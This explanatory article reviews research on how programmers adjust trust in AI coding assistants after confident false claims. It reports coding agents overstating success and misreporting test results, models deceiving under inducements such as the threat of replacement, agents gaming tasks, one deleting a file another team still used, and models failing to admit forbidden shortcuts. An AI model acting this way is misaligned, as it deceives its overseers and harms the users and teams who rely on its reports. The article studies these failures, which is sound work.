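# How programmers adjust their trust in AI coding partners after confident false claims

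## What well-calibrated trust in a programming partner means

AI coding assistants use large language models to help people write software. Some complete a line as the programmer types, and others answer questions in a chat window. The newest kind, coding agents, edit files and run commands by themselves and then report back. All of them sometimes make false statements about code, or about their own work, without any sign of doubt. Programmers therefore face the question of how much they should trust an assistant, and how that trust should change when they discover a false statement. Research on trust in machines began decades before these assistants existed.

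Suppose a web shop charges some customers twice when they double-click the "Pay" button. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug while she answers email. Ten minutes later, the agent reports, "Fixed the double charge. All tests pass." (Tests are small programs that check whether the code does what it should.) The changes look sensible, so she merges them into the code the whole team ships. The next morning, the shop is still charging people twice. The agent had run only 40 of the 300 tests, and none of those 40 covered payments.

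Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a similar real case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. A user's server kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code was discarding every chunk of database instructions because each chunk began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, but its claim about what the edit achieved was false, and this came to light only when the user restarted the server.

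Whether the web shop's programmer trusted the agent too much depends on how reliable it actually was at this kind of task and on what she could see of its work. If its last two hundred reports had all been right, she would have had little reason to read every line behind the next one.

### What a human pair sees

The usual comparison is with a human colleague, and programmers have an established way of working closely with one, called pair programming. *All I Really Need to Know About Pair Programming* (Williams and Kessler, 2000) describes it as two programmers working on the same code at one computer. One, the driver, types while the other, commonly called the navigator, continuously reviews the work. In a survey the paper cites, about 90% of pair programmers named continuous analysis and review as the navigator's main job.

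When one partner had written code alone, over half of these programmers reviewed it once the pair got back together. Teams practising extreme programming, the method that made pairing popular, threw such code away and rewrote it together. Nobody in the survey merged it unreviewed. The article is advocacy and, by its own account, much of its evidence is anecdotal. But it also advises partners to trust each other's judgement, so the reviewing was evidently not a sign of distrust.

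In *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming* (2007), Chong and Hurlbutt followed professional pairs on two teams for four months and found no consistent division of labour between driver and navigator apart from the typing. Partners of equal expertise moved together between fine detail and overall design, but when expertise was unequal, the more expert partner dominated. The partners also shared a great deal of context. In one exchange, the programmer at the keyboard deleted a line and predicted that the code would now fail. His partner agreed before he had finished explaining why, and a moment later they both saw the errors on the screen. Partners working this way would probably notice a confident false claim quickly.

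### What each kind of assistant shows

With completion in the editor, the programmer remains the driver. She sees each suggested line before she accepts it, and although the suggestion implies things such as that a function exists, it contains no statement about work done. Chat adds explicit claims in prose about how a library behaves or why a bug occurs. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) classifies such a dialogue partner as a "co-navigator". The programmer typically still copies the code over and runs it, so she sees the result herself.

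With an agent, the roles reverse. The agent writes the code and runs the tests, which leaves the human to act as navigator, though they often aren't following the work. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own tasks and then had them draw their workflows. An older framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots has one stage, Monitor, for the time when the machine is running. Describing the developers' workflows required a second stage, Wait, in which nobody is watching. One participant said, "I just watch YouTube". The developers also treated Review as a separate stage, in which they read the changes, run tests and try out the feature after the agent has finished. A developer who has waited starts the review without having seen the work, and Yang and colleagues point out that the agent's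 report then often becomes the main account of what it did.

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked 171 users of coding agents how tasks should be divided between the human and the agent. Of those who answered, 86% said the final judgement that a change is ready to ship belongs wholly or mainly to the human, and 66% said implementing the change and checking it with tests belongs wholly or mainly to the agent. Under this division, the human decides whether to ship, but the agent produces much of the evidence for that decision. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn groups and their own networks, and they do not generalise from the figures.

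The same survey measured "togetherness", meaning how well each partner understands where the other stands. Among the 140 users who could compare, about as many had reached their best togetherness with an agent as with a human, though those who favoured humans had more pair programming experience. Some developers therefore do feel in step with an agent, but that is different from having watched the tests run.

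### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, people use "trust" to mean at least three things. Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, the programmer's expectation that her partner's output will be right. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting that output or acting on it. Trustworthiness is a property of the partner, how reliable it actually is on the task.

Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticize software engineering research for conflating these concepts. They searched 2,670 papers from the field's leading venues and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of those defined it, and one referred to an established model. Elsewhere they found studies that measured how often developers accept an assistant's suggestions and called the result trust. Some of these studies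 had co-authors at companies that profit from adoption.

The distinction matters in practice because a merge looks the same in the log whatever the reason for it. The programmer in the web shop may have expected the fix to be right. She may have doubted it but merged it anyway because a deadline was an hour away. Baltes and colleagues note that many developers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. Or she may have trusted the team's tests to catch the agent's mistakes, a substitution that Baltes and colleagues call "trust laundering". A warning about the agent's error rate might change her mind if she expected the fix to be right, but it would do little if she merged because of the deadline. If she relied on the tests, she has little protection when the agent's false claim is about the tests themselves.

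The model of trust that psychologists use most, published by Mayer and colleagues in 1995, bases trust on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. A colleague can have all three, but some philosophers hold that a program cannot be an object of trust because it cannot betray anyone. A narrower definition of trust, as an expectation that the output is right, avoids that dispute and fits both human and AI partners, though the evidence for that expectation differs between them. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) observe that reviewers judge a human contributor partly by track record, familiarity with that part of the system and responsiveness to questions, and that these cues become less direct when an AI wrote the change.

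Philosophers also distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which matches the partner's real trustworthiness. Baltes and colleagues give the example of forged performance reports. Someone who believes them has evidence for their trust, but the trust is not well-grounded. Similarly, two hundred reports of passing tests from a coding agent are a track record only to the extent that somebody checked them, because the agent's own reliability is in question.

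### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Parasuraman and Riley defined the standard terms for studying automation in 1997. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or judgement. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a job by designers or managers who disregard the effects on the people in it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse in *Trust in automation* (2004). The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

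Lee and See connect both failures to trust through calibration, the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, leads to misuse, and distrust, where trust falls short of capability, leads to disuse. They also distinguish the resolution of trust from its specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

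For coding assistants, specificity may well be the hardest of these to achieve. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time about syntax and 60% of the time about whether its own fix works. A programmer who sees equal numbers of both and expects 79% across the board is right on average, but she trusts the syntax too little and the fixes too much. She will double-check syntax she could have accepted, and she will merge the payments fix without checking it enough. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in a small study that interviewed 15 professional engineers and observed them at work. The engineers gave similar trust to security-critical code and to boilerplate, the standard scaffolding that projects reuse, and nothing in the tool indicated that the risks differed.

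### The four outcomes

For any single claim, the programmer either accepts it or rejects it, and the claim is either right or wrong.

| | The claim is right | The claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The programmer accepts it** | Appropriate acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **The programmer rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

We learn little from an acceptance rate because it combines the two cells in the table's top row. Two familiar tendencies push people towards opposite errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to drop an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative, leads to under-reliance.

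Real work doesn't fit the table neatly. Reliance comes in degrees, as Lee and See concede, and programmers often keep part of a suggestion and rewrite the rest. In the database case, the user could reasonably have kept much of the new code while rejecting the claim that it solved the problem, so the table has to be applied to individual claims rather than whole contributions.

Luck also complicates the definition. Rahman and colleagues describe over-reliance in code review as approving plausible code without adequate scrutiny. By that standard, a reviewer who approves a change without reading it has over-relied even if the change turns out to be fine, whereas in the table the same act is appropriate acceptance. Neither usage is wrong, but because the table is based on results, a careless programmer with a good assistant will score well on it for quite a while.

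Over-reliance and under-reliance also affect different people. Baltes and colleagues note that bugs and security holes from AI-generated code surface with a delay and often affect someone other than the programmer, such as a reviewer, a security team, or the users. Under-reliance wastes the programmer's own time immediately, as she rewrites code that already worked. This difference probably makes programmers more inclined to accept the assistant's code, however reliable they believe it is.

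### Two things called calibration

Machine learning researchers use "calibration" in a different sense. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that, for example, 80% of the claims it marks as 80% likely are true. This definition doesn't involve the user, whereas Lee and See's compares a person's trust with what the model can do. Their idea also applies to behaviour. A programmer's reliance on the partner is calibrated when it follows the partner's actual reliability from claim to claim.

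A model can be well calibrated when its users' trust is not, and the reverse is also possible. A model might attach accurate probabilities to its claims while its users ignore them or the interface never displays them. Another assistant might be poorly calibrated, wording every claim with the same certainty when about 70% are right. An experienced user might still do well with it by learning which sorts of claim to test. The report in the web shop was poorly calibrated, since "All tests pass" included no sign of doubt. Whether her trust was also poorly calibrated when she merged depends on how often such reports from that agent were correct and how easily she could have checked this one.

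A programmer can accept an assistant's claims exactly as often as they are right and still make worse decisions than if she had accepted them all. Suppose 80 of an assistant's 100 claims are right, and she accepts 80 at random. On average, she accepts 64 right claims and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right claims and 4 wrong ones, so she decides correctly 68 times. Accepting everything would have given her 80 correct decisions. She can do better than that only if she has some way to tell which claims to doubt.

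## Which false claims coding assistants make, and how often

The subject of a claim can help programmers decide whether to doubt it. An assistant may recommend a package, describe how code behaves, report what it has done and checked, or explain why something broke. Some of these kinds of claims are false more often than others, and some are much easier to catch when they are false.

### Packages and functions that do not exist

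Most software relies on packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Assistants sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. They can also invent functions and command options, but a program that calls a missing function usually stops with an error the first time that line runs. Installing an invented package normally fails too, because the registry has nothing to send. But if an attacker has worked out which names assistants tend to invent and has registered one of them, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

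Spracklen and colleagues checked 576,000 code samples from 16 models of 2024 for invented packages. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open-source models 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.63%, and GPT-5.4-mini the highest, 5.02%. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the top models. Commercial models have hardly improved, though. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, already had a rate of 3.59%.

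These rates vary a good deal with the task. All five models invented more Python packages than JavaScript ones (5.13% against 1.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6). They also did worse on questions written by a language model than on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The question set has been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on it, in which case their real rates are higher. Most of the five models now have successors. Churilov tested only plain code generation, whereas an agent that runs the install command can detect the failure and try again.

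Asking a second assistant may not expose an invented package name, because all five models invented the same 104 names. Of those, 54 are a single edit away from a real package's name. Attackers have made little use of invented names so far. Of 2,282 such names, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware.

Even the simplest claim, that a package exists, is easy to misjudge. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper put the rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted correct code as wrong. The name a Python program uses to load a package can differ from the package's name in the registry (programs load PyYAML as `yaml`), and the earlier method treated many such names as inventions. A programmer who searches the registry for the name used in the code can make the same mistake and reject a correct suggestion.

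### What the code does

Programmers can check whether a package exists by looking it up in a registry. Claims about how code behaves take more work to check, and few researchers have tried to check them in bulk. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, did so for one project, a 21,000-line Python tool written entirely by Claude over several weeks in response to 678 user instructions. Language models from two competing companies split Claude's replies into single statements and compared about 3,900 of them with the code, the project's history and what happened to the project later. A human then rechecked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with nearly all.

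The Claude scorer marked 94.3% of simple factual claims, such as how many tests had passed, as correct. The figure was 91.1% for explanations of how existing code works and 89.3% for diagnoses of a fault's cause, a difference small enough to be chance. It was 79.4% for proposed fixes, but that counts every proposal the user rejected as a failure. Without those, it rises to 93.4%. These gaps are much smaller than in the earlier example of an assistant that is good at syntax and poor at judging its own fixes, so in this project the type of claim alone would have been a poor guide to what to check.

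The error rate per statement is low, but a reply contains many statements, and between 21% and 23% of Claude's replies included at least one factual error, even with the proposals left out. Errors also appear alongside correct statements. In one reply, Claude correctly reported which nine fields a change had affected but misidentified which of two routines handled the rest. Thirteen minutes later, while working out why four tests still failed, it reached the opposite conclusion. A user who had checked the nine fields would have had good reason to believe the claim about the routines too.

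This is a single project in which one family of models reverse-engineered Apple software. That work is unusual, so the project's percentages can't be assumed to apply to web development.

### What the agent did and checked

The best evidence on work reports, the agent's accounts of what it changed and achieved, comes from logs of real sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from public code repositories whose developers have installed a tool that records them. By September 2026, it had almost 18,000 sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined an earlier release of this collection with a second source and flagged where users objected to something the agent had done or said.

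Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these flags, all for inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. For 56 of the resulting claims, they could not determine from the logs what had happened. Two researchers independently sorted the other 339 into eleven subtypes.

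| Category (share of 339 claims) | Subtype | Claims | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misreported observations** (13.3%) | Quantities | 11 | A number conflicts with the record or goes beyond it |
| | Action history | 13 | The agent did not do what it reports, or did it at another time |
| | Check outcomes | 21 | A check did not give the result in the report |
| **Misattributed evidence** (8.3%) | Source | 3 | The information came from somewhere else |
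| | Object | 13 | The work or result belongs to a different feature or component |
| | State | 12 | The work or result belongs to a different version |
| **Overstated task success** (69.3%) | Completeness | 110 | A required part is missing |
| | Condition handling | 71 | The code fails in a situation that the claim covers |
| | Intermediate results as proof | 56 | An edit or a partial check stands in for the final effect |
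| **Faulty technical explanations** (12.4%) | Causes | 25 | The agent presents a guess as the established cause |
| | Technical rules | 17 | A stated rule about how a tool behaves is wrong |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

Agents usually did real work but claimed it had achieved more than it had. They seldom made up work outright. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository. Another raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the web page explicitly requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied. A third reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy" when the service was healthy but still running the old version.

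The database case from the previous section belongs with the 56 claims that treat an intermediate result as proof. The agent claimed that the tables would exist before anything queried them. For that to be true, the server had to call a setup routine when it started, the routine had to pass on the instructions for creating tables, and the database had to carry them out. The agent added the calls, but the routine discarded all the instructions. A reader who compared the agent's report with its edit would have found the new calls where the agent said they were. To find the fault, she would have had to read the routine closely or start the server and look for the tables. The agent could truthfully have reported that it had added calls to create the tables at startup and had not yet tried them.

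The 69.3% covers only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users are likely to complain when a feature still doesn't work, but they may never notice a wrong explanation of a bug that has already been fixed, so the real share of faulty explanations could well be higher than 12.4%.

### Why a fault occurred

Explanations of faults tend to become more certain than the evidence supports as they are passed along. Yang and colleagues describe an audio program that played no sound. The agent delegated an assessment, which suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. In the final report, this became a flat statement that the component produces a stream without audio data. Nothing the agent had observed singled out that component, and neither did later tests.

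An agent may also dismiss evidence that the developer gives it. In a session that Tang and colleagues reproduce, a developer pasted in an error message that named specific files. The agent answered that those files did not exist in the current project and blamed out-of-date settings at the hosting service. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors from the same files. Tang and colleagues attribute 41% of such wrong diagnoses to the agent acting before it had gathered enough information.

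Leith gives an example in which Claude followed one wrong explanation with another. The user could not find a file that Claude had mentioned, and Claude said the file was in Claude's separate workspace. When Claude ran the same command there and could not find the file either, it suggested that something had wiped it. In fact the file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had silently failed. A mistaken diagnosis like this can do more harm than a wrong number, since the programmer may spend an afternoon trying to fix something that was never broken.

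### Unsupported is not the same as false

The statement about the audio component might be true. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go further than the evidence, which they call support gaps. If the agent in the web shop had run its 40 tests and the other 260 would have passed too, "All tests pass" would have been true, but the agent would have had no grounds for saying so. Both kinds matter to a programmer because the report gives her less assurance than it seems to.

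Yang and colleagues estimated how common unfaithful reports are by drawing 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, excluding those they had already used, and taking one report from each where they could. Of the 435 that qualified as work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those 162, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. "Unfaithful" covers support gaps as well as contradicted claims, so the share of reports with an outright falsehood may be lower than 37%. A claim did not count as unfaithful merely because it lacked a test. The researchers also left claims unresolved when the logs held too little information to judge them, but kept those reports in the total, which lowers the figure.

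The 37% figure also depends on which sessions and reports were sampled. The developers in SWE-chat chose to log and publish their work, and about 69% of the data comes from a single product, Claude Code. The data includes no private company code. Sessions whose output the developer threw away may have left no log, so some of the worst failures are probably missing too. The researchers also took one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be chosen than the only report in a short one. Yang and colleagues decline to treat 37% as the rate for the whole collection. The figure is good evidence that unfaithful claims in work reports are common, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often a particular team's agent makes them.

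### Is it getting worse?

Tang and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. It found 16,118, and human annotators judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. The only more common problems were breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%).

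Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, which is partly why Yang and colleagues call it a growing concern. But episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message over the same period, so the data don't quite show that false reports became more frequent. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per hundred messages while the share of false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would have fallen from 2 to 1.5 per hundred messages.

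False reports make up a larger share of the episodes in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), and command-line sessions cluster in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the rise in each was too small to distinguish from chance. At least part of the overall rise may reflect people moving to command-line tools, which leave the agent more to do and report on.

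A larger problem is that this method finds only the errors somebody challenged. In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck a finished task item by item. The agent answered that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address, and the program failed because a column was missing from the database. If he had tried something else first, the log would have contained no objection, and Tang and colleagues would not have counted the false claim. The method also misses errors that developers fix themselves without comment. If people check less as they delegate more, recorded false reports could fall even as the actual number rises.

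Yang and colleagues' random sample avoids this problem because they compared reports with the logs whether or not anyone had complained. But they give only one overall figure and no trend. The two studies also aren't independent, since one based its categories on the other's flags and both drew on SWE-chat.

### Why confident wording means so little

"Done", "All clean" and "10/10" read the same whether or not they are true. A human colleague may sound hesitant when unsure, but a coding agent has to learn to do this in training, and there are reasons to think that training does little to teach it.

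Developers train these models partly with automatic scoring, such as running tests on the code a model has written. The test score is the same whether the model's closing message is careful or boastful. Tang and colleagues suggest that training currently rewards working code and answers that look finished more than honest reporting, because honest reporting is harder to measure. They did not test this hypothesis.

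When the grader is a language model that reads the report, confident wording may even raise the score. Yang and colleagues cite a workshop study by Advani in which confident closing language could sway such graders. They also cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The size of the effect depends on the grader. In another test they mention, stock persuasive answers with no information about the task won fewer than 1% of comparisons.

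Penalising false claims would not be enough to make agents report accurately, because an agent can avoid false claims by reporting almost nothing. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, and one was wrong. Withdrawing the whole list would remove the error but also the six correct entries. Yang and colleagues propose giving graders an overstated, an accurate and an over-hedged report on the same piece of work. All three should get equal credit for the work, but only the accurate one should score well as a report. It is not yet known whether training on such scores would make agents more truthful.

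Hedges are also currently a poor guide to whether a claim is true. For example, after a 19-millisecond test with a stand-in for the real system, an agent wrote that a plugin "should start normally", but the plugin hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

### Error or deception

The false claims described so far could all be honest mistakes. Programmers who discover a false report often wonder whether the agent "lied", and one practical way to judge is to check what the agent had already seen. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea as the basis for a test. It defines deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the actual situation, and it ensures that the agent has the relevant facts. For example, if a tool reports that a file does not exist and the agent still claims to have downloaded it, ignorance can't explain the false claim.

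The study tested nine models on 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral version and in a version that added an inducement to deceive, such as a reward or a threat of replacement. On tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, the models deceived in 2% to 24% of neutral runs and in 27% to 81% of runs with an inducement. One inducement was the opportunity to deceive without being checked very closely. In one example, a system checks only whether the attachments are complete and accepts the agent's claims about everything else. Many programmers who merge code based on an agent's report create much the same conditions.

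On coding tasks, the neutral deception rates ranged from 1.6% for GPT 5.6-Sol to 22.2% for Claude Sonnet 5, and the induced rates from about 11% to 68%. These rates also include gaming the tests, so the tool-use figures are the better guide to false reporting. The scenarios are artificial, and models seem to react to how obvious the temptation is. When Xu and colleagues applied all four kinds of inducement to Claude Opus 5 at once, its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and it refused far more often.

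An agent can contradict evidence it has seen without intending to deceive. Leith caught Claude stating that a program called certain functions "millions of times". Claude had counted the calls itself 33 seconds earlier, and the highest count was 296,681. Two and a half minutes later, it wrote the correct numbers into a report. It had nothing to gain from the exaggeration and made no effort to maintain it, so carelessness is the more plausible explanation. In the database case, no tool output had contradicted the agent before the user did. Knowing what an agent had seen helps distinguish that kind of ignorance from the other cases, but it doesn't show whether an agent was careless or dishonest.

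### Cheating on the task

An agent can also cheat by fooling whatever measures success instead of doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's news report on the launch, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Since Google makes both the model at 8.0% and the one at 62.8%, a programmer who has learned how far to trust one version of an assistant should be cautious about trusting other versions to the same degree.

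These rates measure cheating, which is different from false reporting. The agent in the database case made a false claim without cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a Gray Swan run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, so it made no false claim. An agent might also cheat and openly say so.

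Agents that cheat don't reliably admit it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five took shortcuts that the rules forbade. When the testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

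## How closely programmers check an AI partner and a human partner

Because AI agents don't reliably report their mistakes and shortcuts, a programmer often has to find a false claim by checking work that looks fine. How closely she checks may depend on whether her partner is an AI or a human. In studies of people writing code with a partner, participants checked the AI less closely than the human. People who review finished code, by contrast, say they are stricter with AI-written code, but experiments and public records show that they treat AI-written and human-written code much more similarly than they say.

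### Writing code with a partner

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) gave 19 computer science students 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a small password manager. Twelve worked in pairs. The other seven each worked with GitHub Copilot, which at the time offered completions in the editor, and thought aloud as they went. The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each beginning when somebody needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and noted how each one ended. In some, the person came to understand what the partner had contributed, while in others the person accepted it without fully understanding it, with a remark such as "Fine with me". The researchers call the second outcome "trust", though it is closer to reliance.

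The share of episodes in which programmers accepted something without fully understanding it was more than twice as large with Copilot as in human pairs. Human pairs had about twice as many episodes per session (35 against 18), many of them quick questions that the partner could answer at once. But about one in eight of the human pairs' episodes broke off because something unrelated came up, which hardly ever happened with Copilot.

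Copilot also helped its users catch a mistake. Most of them had never worked with the project's database library and forgot the command that saves changes. Copilot often suggested the command in one function, and they then realised that the other functions needed it too.

The study's main result is less certain than "twice as often" sounds. The statistical test counted 336 episodes, but these came from 13 sessions, so two or three unusually easy-going participants could account for much of the difference. One person classified the episodes, and four others checked a sample. The classification also depended on what people said aloud. People naturally say "I get it" when a human partner explains something, but they don't need to tell Copilot that they understand. Some of the acceptance that looked uncritical may therefore have come from people who understood the code and didn't mention it.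 The study also didn't measure how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, so it is evidence of lighter checking but not direct evidence of over-reliance.

An older experiment, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), tracked eye movements rather than talk. It had 21 students build Minesweeper under three conditions: with an early version of Copilot, as the driver in a human pair, and as the navigator in a human pair. Eye-tracking data was usable for 15 of them. The tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, which researchers take as a sign that the person is processing what is there. On average, the students made 2.10 fixations on each word or symbol of code with Copilot, 2.33 as navigator and 2.38 as driver. They looked at each one for a total of 585 milliseconds with Copilot, 664 as navigator and 696 as driver.

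The navigator is the fairer comparison, since a driver has to look at code while typing it. That comparison leaves a gap of about 12% in looking time. In equal periods, the students produced 19 lines on average with Copilot and 15 as navigator, so the same amount of looking had to cover more code, which may explain some of the gap. Easier code probably doesn't explain it, because programmers who didn't know where the code came from rated both kinds as equally readable. Al Madi also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection. The experiment therefore supports Welter and colleagues' result, but the effect is modest, and the participants were students using a tool that is now four years old.

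### What reviewers say they do

Most professional teams also check code after it is written. The author opens a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the shared code, and colleagues comment on it before one approves it. Coding agents now open pull requests too.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the AI's work, 24.3% reported the same for both, and 10.9% reported higher initial trust in the AI's. High or very high trust was more common for human work (52.7%) than for AI work (15.5%).

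The survey also asked what reviewers typically do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time they have. 19.4% would block approval until somebody resolved the doubt if the author was human, compared with 43.9% if the author was an AI. The share who would approve the change and note the doubt was 19.8% for human authors and 5.5% for AI authors.

Reviewers also reported relying on different evidence when approving changes. For human-authored changes, the most common reason to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-authored changes, it was that the reviewer could personally reason through the critical cases (55.2%), and only 23.8% chose the tests. More reviewers said they would run or inspect the tests for AI-authored changes than for human-authored ones (65.0% against 52.1%), but fewer would treat the result as enough.

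Still, respondents didn't report checking AI-authored changes more overall. They chose about three methods of verifying difficult logic whether the author was an AI or a human. A smaller share said they would run through the code in their heads for AI-authored changes (46.2% against 56.4%), even though many insisted on their own reasoning before approving. About half gave the same approval criterion for both authors.

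A second paper from the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), examines whether reviewers are willing to spend time on AI-authored pull requests. Most didn't reject them merely for being AI-authored. They wanted a change of limited size, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a human who would answer questions and maintain the code. A reviewer who gets all of these from a human colleague and few of them from an agent has good grounds for trusting the agent's pull request less. Lower trust in the survey is therefore not necessarily a bias, and the survey could not test whether it was.

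### What happens in public projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied real pull requests on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Of 33,596 pull requests from coding agents, 61% received no review from either a human or an AI. The projects in that sample differ widely in how much reviewing they do, so this figure doesn't by itself show that programmers neglect agents' work. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the humans' went without review. At least one human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'.

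Humans, however, reviewed 16.5% of human-authored pull requests without any AI reviewer, compared with only 5.7% of agent-authored ones. About a quarter of human comments on agent-authored pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failing check. On human-authored pull requests, fewer than 2% were. The remaining comments are hard to interpret because Duma and colleagues put detailed criticism in the same category as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me").

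*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a larger gap. In its data, 50.2% of agent-authored pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-authored ones. The pull request's own author was the only human in the discussion in 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests and 21.5% of human-authored ones. Whether this means less independent checking depends on who counts as the author. The person who gave the agent the task is a second reviewer if the agent is the author, but is reviewing her own work if the agent is only a tool. In the web shop, the programmer was hardly an outside reviewer even though she hadn't written any of the fix, because she had asked for it and wanted it finished.

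More discussion doesn't always mean closer checking. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers may have checked the AI-generated code more closely, or it may have needed more fixing. A reviewer may also read every line, find nothing to criticise and leave no comment.

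### The same code with a different label

In real projects, AI-written and human-written changes differ in size, quality and purpose. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers show people the same code and vary only the label that says whether a human or an AI wrote it.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*. They asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision to one snippet. The revision was right or wrong, the code was simple or complex, and the label was "human" or "AI". Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that it altered the effect of complexity.

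Labels could still have a small effect, which even an experiment of this size can miss. But if AI authorship alone made reviewers as strict as Rahman and colleagues' respondents say they are, a difference should probably have shown up. The result on complexity is worrying because reviewers most need to catch mistakes in complex code.

Reviewers may look at the code differently and still reach the same decision. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for only some participants. People looked at a passage for longer when it had the label. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages, but about 15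 seconds, an increase of 60%, for a passage of 25 lines.

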